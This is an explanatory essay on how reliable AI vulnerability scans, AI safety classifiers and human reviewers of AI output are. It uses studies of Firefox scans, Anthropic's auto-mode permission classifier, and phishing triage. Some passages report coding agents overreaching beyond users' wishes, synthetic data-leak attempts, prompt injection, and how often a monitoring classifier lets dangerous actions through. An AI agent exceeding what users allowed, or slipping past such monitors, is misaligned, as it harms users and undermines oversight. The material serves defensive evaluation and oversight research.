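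Checking findings before reporting them takes time but seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that verifies each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. These are the project's own figures, and maintainers may find 120 reports easier to handle than 5,087.

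### Two scans of Firefox

A clean result is harder to test, because the flaws a scan missed stay hidden until someone else finds them. This happened with Firefox, which two Claude models scanned within a few months of each other.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the scan | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Release with the fixes | Mostly Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
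| High severity | 14 | 180 |

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-week Opus scan, which started with the part of the browser that runs JavaScript and then expanded to nearly 6,000 C++ files. Mythos Preview later found about twelve times as many vulnerabilities, a total that even Schneier called "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

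New code can't explain much of the difference. Firefox 150 came only two releases after Firefox 148, and Mozilla's published examples include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. Bugs that old were already in the code when Opus scanned it, though Opus may not have read the files that contained them.

But the scanning method changed along with the model. After fixing the flaws from the Opus scan, Mozilla built its own harness, the software that lets a model run code and tools. The harness ran many copies of the model in parallel, each searching a chosen file for flaws and writing tests to confirm them. Mozilla first used it with Opus 4.6 and found "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scan had missed, so the 22 flaws from Anthropic's scan understate what the older model could do. Mozilla and Anthropic also did not publish how much computing each scan used.

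The two counts may not measure quite the same thing either. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and 22 of them led to vulnerabilities of high or moderate severity. The 271 from the Mythos scan include 11 of low severity. Without those, the total is 260, still almost twelve times 22. If all 112 reports had counted, the 271 would be only 2.4 times as many.

If all 271 flaws were in the code that Opus read, it found 22 of at least 293 flaws, or 7.5 percent. Counting all 112 reports as vulnerabilities raises this to 29 percent. If only half of the 271 were in that code, the 22 make up 14 percent of the total. Under each of these assumptions, Opus missed more than two thirds of the known flaws.

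However, a developer who assumed a file was safe because the scan gave no warning about it would usually have been right, almost entirely because most files had no known flaw. If the 293 flaws were in 293 different files out of 6,000, a file had a 4.9 percent chance of containing one before the scan and a 4.5 percent chance after the scan reported nothing about it.

### More flaws after the second scan

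The Mythos scan also missed some flaws. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs in Firefox. Of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April, people outside Mozilla reported 41. Roughly another 75 were found by other AI models and by techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes.

In November, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new security model had helped find another 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity, according to *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026). If all 81 already existed in April, the Mythos scan found at most 180 of 261 serious flaws, or 69 percent. Some may be newer, since Firefox changed a good deal between April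 and November.

CVE counts can be a misleading measure of what AI scans find. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs, including those from Mythos, under three CVE IDs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds itself. Its count will therefore rise even if Firefox gets no worse. VulnCheck could trace only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, but that figure has the same problem.

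### Flaws that don't crash

Most of the serious Firefox bugs were probably memory errors. The tool AddressSanitizer detects these as the program runs, so a model can try an attack and immediately check whether it worked. There is no such signal when the shop's order page shows one customer's order to another.

Security specialists call this kind of flaw an IDOR, for "insecure direct object reference". Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how many IDORs AI models find in code. 80.0 percent of Mythos's warnings were correct, but it found only 13.9 percent of the flaws. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2 percent, the best result of any model without extra tooling, and about 76.5 percent of its warnings were correct.

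A clean result from Mythos would therefore be very weak evidence that the order page is safe. With a miss rate of 86.1 percent and no false alarms, its likelihood ratio would be 1.16, which lowers a 10 percent chance of a flaw to 8.7 percent. A clean result from Opus 5 would lower it to 6.4 percent. Semgrep sells code scanners, and it could test Mythos only inside an Anthropic security product, which may partly explain Mythos's low detection rate.

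The model that found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox ranked fifteenth of seventeen at finding the kind of flaw that the shop has. Someone who had read only about the Firefox results could easily have missed this.

### Three models on the same code

If one model misses so much, a team might try several. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test of three models by Echo, a software security company. Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, the same code from three widely used open-source projects. All the models used the same vulnerability-hunting framework and validation process.

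The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

Severity ratings were again too high. The models rated 45 percent of the issues high or critical, and 26 percent kept that rating after validation. Testing showed that one issue, in a package with more than 350 million downloads a month, was low severity. GLM-5.3 had rated it critical, Mythos had rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol had classified it as documented behaviour, not a vulnerability.

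No single model was the best choice. Mythos found the most issues overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one project, and GLM-5.3 found some issues that the other two missed. The scans cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Echo sells help with this problem, so it has an interest in the conclusion that one model isn't enough.

### Estimating what all three missed

The small overlap is also evidence about the flaws that nobody found. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count how many in a second catch carry marks. If few do, the lake must hold many more fish than anyone has caught.

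The same reasoning works for flaws. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 flaws in a program and reviewer B finds 15, with 5 in common. A found a third of B's flaws. If those are typical, A found a third of all the flaws, so there are about 60:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{20\times 15}{5}=60$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of flaws each reviewer found, $m$ is the number both found, and $\hat N$ is the estimated total. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, which leaves about 60 − 30 = 30 that neither saw. The method doesn't work for the two Firefox scans because Mozilla had fixed most of the flaws from the Opus scan before the Mythos scan could find them again.

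For Echo's three models, a method by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model finds issue $i$, assume for now that it is the same for all three models, and assume that they search independently. Write $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the numbers of issues that no model, exactly one model and exactly two models find. On average,

$$f_0=\sum_i(1-p_i)^3,\qquad f_1=3\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^2,\qquad f_2=3\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)$$

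The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives

$$f_0\;\ge\;\frac{f_1^2}{3f_2}=\frac{100^2}{3\times 20}\approx 167$$

Adding the 121 known issues gives a total of at least 288. Correcting the formula for small samples gives 278. All three models together would then have found at most 42 to 44 percent of the issues. This calculation is not Echo's own, and it uses only the published counts.

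The estimate of unseen issues is also rough, because it depends heavily on the number of issues that two models found, which was 20. With 15 such issues the estimate would be 222, and with 25 it would be 133.

The estimate of 288 could be too low or too high if its assumptions fail. If some issues are easier to find than others, the true total is higher, which is why the result is a minimum. But if each model specialises, the estimate can be far too high. For example, if each model found every flaw in its own third of the code and none elsewhere, their findings wouldn't overlap, and the formula would give an infinite number of unseen flaws when the models had found them all. Echo's models did best on different projects, so they may have specialised a little. Differences in overall skill between the models also push the estimate up.

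False alarms that survived validation would also inflate the estimated total, because each is likely to come from only one model. If 30 of the 100 issues that only one model reported were not real, the estimated total would fall to about 173, and the models would have found 53 percent of it.

Echo's counts are close to what chance would produce if there were 288 issues and each model found a random sixth of them. On average, 100 issues would then be found by exactly one model, 20 by exactly two, and 1.3 by all three. The actual counts were 100, 20 and 1. The first two match because they were used to make the estimate. The third was not, and it gives no sign that some issues were much easier to find than others, though a single issue is very little evidence.

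### Different findings and shared blind spots

Research suggests that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, although Echo's study might seem to show that their mistakes are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give about 33 percent.

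Software engineers had met the same problem long before. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people each wrote a program to the same specification without consulting one another. Advocates of this approach, called multiversion programming, hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote would nearly always be right. In a million tests, the programs were mostly very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

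These results are compatible with Echo's. Models that each find only a small share of the flaws will usually miss the same ones, even if they have no common weakness and their findings rarely overlap. If each of three models finds a random sixth of the flaws, any two will both find only 3 percent of them and both miss 69 percent, and all three will miss 58 percent.

The models may also share a weakness that Echo's counts could not reveal. A flaw that no model can recognise appears on none of their lists, so it doesn't affect the measured overlap. The table compares two imaginary sets of projects that would both have produced Echo's results. The last column assumes that a change has at most one flaw and that the models never raise false alarms.

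| Issues the models can find | Issues no model can find | Share found by the three together | Chance of a flaw after three clean scans, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 | 0 | 42% | 6.0% |
| 288 | 212 | 24% | 7.8% |

Even in the better case, three clean scans are weaker evidence of safety than a single "safe" verdict from the shop's hypothetical reviewer, which lowered the chance of a flaw to 2.4 percent. Under the same assumptions, it would take 13 such models to find 90 percent of the findable issues. The real number would probably be higher, because the first few models would find the easy issues and leave the harder ones.

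Shared blind spots can also come from the set-up, as in the earlier example of ten reviews with the same prompt. Echo gave all three models the same hunting framework, which makes the comparison fair. But if the framework steers models away from some part of the code, all three will miss the flaws there.

Some of the variety may come from differences between runs rather than between models. Anthropic warns customers that two scans by the same model can give different findings. If Echo had run Mythos three times, the overlap might have been almost as small. Running each model several times would show how much a team gains from buying access to a second company's model, compared with paying for another run of the one it has.

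Using several models is therefore much more useful for finding flaws than for showing that none are left. If each model finds a different sixth of the flaws, the second scan of the shop's software will find nearly as many new problems as the first. If the second scan finds nothing, the colleague learns little from it.

A scan that finds nothing is stronger evidence of safety when there is a record of what the model tried. Some years ago, researchers showed Mozilla several ways to break out of Firefox's sandbox, the walled-off process that limits the damage a malicious page can do. They did it by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript builds its objects. In response, Mozilla froze these templates so that nothing could alter them. When its engineers read the logs of the AI scans in 2026, they saw that the models had tried this method many times and that the frozen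 templates had stopped them each time.

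## How human reviewers perform and how they use AI verdicts

When an AI reviewer misses a flaw, the person who approves the change may still catch it. How often that happens depends on how many flaws people spot unaided and whether they keep looking after an AI reports no flaws.

### One dangerous command in a long session

A coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times a day, for example to run a test or delete a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

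To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, the classifier that can approve or block the agent's actions in the user's place.

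The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89 percent.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the tester or auto mode had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed and 15 percent of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Under the earlier rule for when further review is worthwhile, the value of a check like this depends on the 5 percent rather than the 13.6 percent.

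The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more permission requests, a decline Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Sixty-two percent of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

An approval given in this way is very weak evidence that a command is safe. If people approve 97 percent of safe commands and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.12, which lowers a 10 percent chance of danger to 9 percent. This estimate is rough because it combines data from ordinary users and paid testers.

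The experiment probably makes people look worse than they are when it matters. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have correctly reasoned that nothing they approved could do any harm. Their task was routine approval, which is different from sitting down to review a change. Anthropic, which sells the product that won the comparison, doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands.

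The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for confirmation. But he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run. Anthropic also claims that auto mode resists hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and Willison wants more independent confirmation of this.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only a little, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

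### One classifier, several miss rates

The 11 percent miss rate was also measured on one set of commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports two other miss rates for the classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

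| Test set | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval | Likelihood ratio of "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | 9–30% | 5.9 |
| 1,053 commands shown to testers | 11% | 9–13% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 4–7% | 17 |

The intervals and ratios are calculated from the published figures, and all three ratios use a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent. Anthropic has changed the classifier over time, so version differences may explain part of the spread. With only 52 real cases, the ratio in the first row could be anywhere from about 3 to 11. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built from deliberately ambiguous requests, found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's, partly because auto mode does not check some file edits.

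Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number", and it results partly from a design choice. The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter checks each action and errs towards blocking, then a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Alone, the filter would miss 6.6 percent of the real overreaching actions and raise false alarms on 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. The slower stage removes about 95 percent of those false alarms, which means far fewer interruptions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. An "allow" verdict is therefore weaker evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 5.9 instead of about 14.

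In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Users know what they meant, so an attentive one should catch this kind of mistake more easily than any classifier. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

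### What careful reviewers catch

People do much better when they have time and know that their job is to find faults, though they still miss a lot. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in twelve small programs and had 29 developers review them. Without AI, the developers took an average of 42 minutes per program and found a median of half the faults. Most of the planted faults made the code harder to maintain and had little to do with security.

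*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared paid human reviewers with two OpenAI models, one trained specifically to criticise code. Both models caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the tasks. It notes that these reviewers do not represent the best that humans can do.

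Reviewers also struggle when they check a small piece of AI output instead of a whole program. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions. Each came with an assertion, a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result. Half the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct and 49 percent of the wrong ones as wrong, and were about equally confident in both cases. A programmer's judgement that an assertion was correct therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.45 (0.74/0.51).

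One function in the paper has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The AI's assertion compares every pair but skips pairs with equal values, when it should skip only the comparison of an item with itself. It would therefore reject a correct answer for a list that contains the same number twice. Interviews with ten programmers suggest that people miss such errors because they often compare each part of the assertion with the function's description, and every part seems to match.

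### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how much people rely on advice. A participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance that she moves:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

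Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from her initial estimate towards an adviser's. It is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 percent when it was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested good advice.

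That is often too little. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate average gives the advice a weight of

$$w=\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_a^2}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the typical size of the person's own errors and $\sigma_a$ that of the adviser's. An equally good adviser deserves a weight of 0.5. One whose errors are half as large deserves 0.8, far more than the 0.48 that people gave to advisers who sounded good.

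In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial agents of differing skill. The participants relied more on the better agents but still gave too much weight to their own judgement, especially with the best advisers. This persisted even when the researchers told them their own accuracy and the adviser's, so not knowing who was more accurate can't be the whole explanation.

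People seem to treat an AI adviser much like a human one. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people making forecasts gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. Asking people whether they trust an AI is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but the donations of those advised by an AI were no different from those of people who had received human advice or none.

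Averaging an AI's safety verdict with a reviewer's own estimate is also a mistake. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the order page starts at 10 percent. The colleague's own reading doubles the odds that the page is safe, which lowers the chance of a flaw to 5.3 percent. The AI's "safe" verdict alone would lower it from 10 to 2.4 percent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they lower it to 1.2 percent, which is lower than either estimate. Averaging the two estimates would give 3.8 percent, about three times too high.

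### When the AI wrongly reports that something is safe

Laboratory studies of advice mostly show that people defer to it too little. Researchers who study automation have long worried about the opposite problem, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. This includes overlooking a danger because the computer raised no alarm.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study, provides the most direct measurement for security verdicts. Bono had 167 professional security analysts sort emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent. Bono told this group that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95 percent of the time.

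The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono had to create errors. For some malicious emails, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a plausible reason, which in one case he took from a harmless email that appeared to come from the same company. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one false "not malicious" and one false "malicious".

| AI's verdict | Truth | Analysts without AI who judged it harmless | Analysts with AI who judged it harmless |
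|---|---|---|---|
| Not malicious | Harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Not malicious | Malicious | 17% | 46% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 52% | 46% |

The false "not malicious" verdict raised the analysts' miss rate from 17 to 46 percent. "Malicious" verdicts, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts spent more time on malicious emails.

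An analyst's judgement that an email was harmless was much weaker evidence if she had already seen the AI's verdict. Among emails that the AI had cleared, an analyst who hadn't seen its verdict was 3.8 times as likely to judge a harmless email harmless as she was to judge a malicious email harmless (0.65/0.17). For an analyst who had seen the verdict, the ratio was 1.9.

Even so, much of the deference was sensible. The 95 percent figure was accurate, because 19 of the 20 emails the AI cleared in each queue were harmless. Over those 20 emails, seeing the verdict prevented an average of four false alarms and added 0.29 missed attacks. That is a good trade unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Analysts earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so those who deferred scored higher. At the shop, a missed flaw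 costs $50,000 on average and a false alarm costs a $400 review, a ratio of 125 to 1, so the same deference would be a mistake.

Bono concludes that companies should let the agent close the emails it judges harmless, as Microsoft's product already does, because analysts who see its verdict tend to agree with it anyway. Analysts who hadn't seen the verdict caught 83 percent of the AI's false "not malicious" verdicts, so the data also support having people check a sample of cleared emails without showing them the verdict.

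But reviewers would probably score lower than 83 percent in real use. The agent had recognised the emails behind the false verdicts as malicious, and emails that do fool it may fool people too. Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed.

### Reviews that start from the AI's list

A list of findings can similarly draw a reviewer's attention away from whatever is not on it. In some of Tufano and colleagues' sessions, the developer began with a review by GPT-4 that contained, on average, 42 percent of the planted faults. The developers kept 89 percent of the issues GPT-4 raised but found hardly any more of the planted faults themselves. Their final reviews contained a median of 50 percent of the planted faults, the same as reviews written without AI.

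If the developers had found half of the faults GPT-4 missed, as they did when working alone, the final reviews would have contained about 71 percent of the faults. Some of the shortfall may arise because people and GPT-4 find the same faults easy to spot. But the developers who started with GPT-4's review also commented on fewer different lines of code, 371 in total compared with 484 for those working alone, and mostly stayed near the places it had pointed out.

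The AI review didn't save time either. Sessions that began with one averaged 56 minutes, compared with 42 for those that didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that people do their own review before looking at the AI's. With only 24 reviews in each condition, their study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Developers may not like that advice. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two tools, one that presented an AI review at the start and one that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to start with the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. However, their own review may add the least when they read the AI's first.

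### Confidence in code written with AI

An early experiment suggested that AI help makes people write less secure code and feel more confident about it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Of the participants, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, which is now long obsolete.

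The people with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. When they had to add a record to a database, 36 percent wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7 percent of those without it. Yet on every task they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. People who distrusted the assistant did better. On a task about restricting access to files, those with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

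The evidence was weaker than the paper's fame suggests. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, and when Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect on security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Later results were mixed. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies. In one, of 58 students, AI help increased critical security bugs by at most 10 percent. In the other, of 25 people, it improved security, but only on the harder problems.

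In their own experiment, Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional developers each do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped many of them produce working code. On the harder task, 91 percent succeeded with it, compared with 45 percent without it. But nobody wrote a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot, and it had no significant effect on the kinds of mistakes they made.

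The developers were overconfident with or without AI. They admitted that their solution was insecure in only 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two developers deliberately mentioned security to Copilot, although the researchers had told all of them that the code's security would be evaluated. So Perry and colleagues' finding that people misjudge the security of their own code has held up better than their finding that AI makes this worse.

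*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional engineers, suggests that developers are thinking about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. If so, the review matters more, because the reviewer may be the first person to ask, for example, who is allowed to see an order.

### Whether explanations help or only persuade

Reviewers may struggle to tell an AI's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones, even when it explains its reasons. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had participants read a model's answers to general knowledge questions, with explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, had an AUROC of 0.75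 to 0.78, so the explanations left out some of the available information about how reliable the answers were.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was right when its explanation began "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues simulated always matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. In the simulation, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers did not improve.

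The participants were not experts, and the models, which included GPT-3.5, were old. A security reviewer can at least compare the explanation with the code. Wording the explanation to match the model's confidence helps only when that confidence is informative, and it barely was in Kaddour and colleagues' tests of finished patches.

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments describing what each assertion did brought no overall improvement in programmers' accuracy. Programmers were less accurate when the comment misdescribed the assertion than when it was correct. Incorrect comments were also worse than no comment, because they raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 without improving accuracy.

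*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used questions that the AI got wrong half the time. Showing people the AI's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, led them to accept more of its answers. In the format that brought acceptance closest to the 50 percent of answers that were right, people still accepted 57 percent, and 41 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong. They accepted about 68 percent of the right answers and 47 percent of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

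There is less evidence from code review itself. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), engineers followed the AI's recommendation most often when it came with a moderate amount of explanation. The experiment did not vary whether the recommendation was right, so we can't tell whether the extra agreement was justified. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such signals affect security analysts' decisions.

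An explanation can still be useful if it shows the reviewer where to look. A reviewer who reads "Line 40 compares the order's owner with the logged-in user" can check that line, while "The page checks who owns the order" gives her no location to check. The same applies to descriptions from the code's author, which can sway both human and AI reviewers through the framing effect.

### Deferring too much and too little

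The protection a human check adds depends heavily on how people carry it out. The table starts with the shop's AI reviewer, whose "safe" verdict lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 to 2.4 percent. It then adds a colleague who also approves the page. Her error rates are taken from the two experiments.

| Colleague's check after the AI says "safe" | Likelihood ratio of her approval | Chance of a flaw after both approve |
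|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% |
| Routine approval, like Anthropic's testers | 1.02 | 2.4% |
| Like Bono's analysts who had seen the AI's verdict | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Like Bono's analysts who had not seen it | 3.8 | 0.6% |

Sorting emails and approving commands are different from reviewing code, so the exact percentages won't carry over. But a routine click after the AI's verdict adds almost no protection. The remaining risk is about half as large if the colleague judges the page before seeing the verdict rather than after.

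Deferring too little to an AI does harm mainly when the AI warns of danger. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If people in their position could overrule the classifier, and a warning didn't change their minds, most of its protection would disappear. Some would surely reconsider after a warning, but *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* and Zonca and colleagues' experiments both suggest that people still trust their first judgement a good deal.

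The shop can guard against both errors by having the colleague record her own view before she opens the AI's review, and by sending the page to the engineer if either she or the AI flags a problem. This will produce more false alarms. If she and the AI each flag 10 percent of safe changes independently, the engineer will receive 19 percent of them. At $400 each, the extra reviews are worth paying for on pages that handle customers' data, but not for a change to the colour of a button.

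People also have limited attention. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read what they are asked to approve when there is less of it and the decision matters to them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

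The shop should test its human reviewers with planted flaws, as it does its AI reviewer. If the colleague finds almost none of the flaws that the AI missed, the shop should stop counting her approval as a second check.

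## Verdicts that come with evidence others can check

An AI reviewer that calls the order page safe can also supply evidence, such as a test that the colleague can run herself. She then relies more on the test and less on the reviewer's track record. Evidence is stronger when it would be harder to produce for a flawed page. If the page leaks addresses, nobody can write a valid proof that it never does, but a model can still write a persuasive paragraph about it.

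An exploit can prove that a page is unsafe. Evidence of safety supports a narrower claim, such as "this attack fails" or "this program never crashes", so whoever relies on the verdict still has to judge how much danger that claim doesn't cover.

### From a written argument to a proof

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What the colleague can do | What she must still trust |
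|---|---|---|
| A written argument | Compare each step with the code | That the argument leaves out no case |
| Tests the AI wrote | Run them again | That they try the dangerous case |
| Tests somebody else wrote | Run them on code whose author hasn't seen them | That the tester thought of this kind of flaw |
| A known exploit that now fails | Run it before and after the change | That the flaw can't be reached another way |
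| A machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker | The checker, the stated property and the model of the machine |

Suppose the reviewer argues that line 40 compares the order's owner with the logged-in user. The colleague can check line 40, but a printable version of the page might fetch the order without running that line.

Rerunning the AI's tests guards against a false report that they passed. But an AI that overlooked order ownership when it wrote the page will probably test it with a customer who looks up her own order, and the flawed page will pass. If the page does check ownership, the colleague can delete that check from a copy of the code and rerun the tests. If they still pass, they provide no evidence about whether the page handles ownership correctly.

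Independent tests are better because the page's author could not fit the code to them. However, most software tests check that a program does what it should, and few check what it must refuse to do. In Siddiq and colleagues' study, most of GPT-4o-mini's working programs were insecure. A known exploit targets a particular flaw, so a failed exploit is better evidence about that flaw than many passed ordinary tests.

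This ranking holds only for evidence about the same claim. A proof that the order page never crashes doesn't show whether it leaks data between customers, while a single test with two customer accounts checks for that directly.

### Patches that stop one attack

A patch that blocked rapid repeated requests to the order page would stop a script from quickly trying one order number after another, but a stranger who sent requests slowly could still read every order.

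In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents write patches like this. They gave eleven agents 213 flaws in C and C++ projects, each with an input that made the program crash. To stop the agents from reciting published fixes, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed.

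They first checked whether each patch stopped the supplied exploit. Then they tried other inputs, found by fuzzing, that triggered the same flaw. Finally, they checked whether the patched program handled harmless inputs the same way as a version they had fixed by hand, and whether it passed the project's own tests. The last column of the table divides the share of patches that passed every check by the share that stopped the supplied exploit.

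| Agent | Stopped the supplied exploit | Stopped the variants too | Passed every check | Passed every check, among those that stopped the supplied exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 61% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 58% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 44% |
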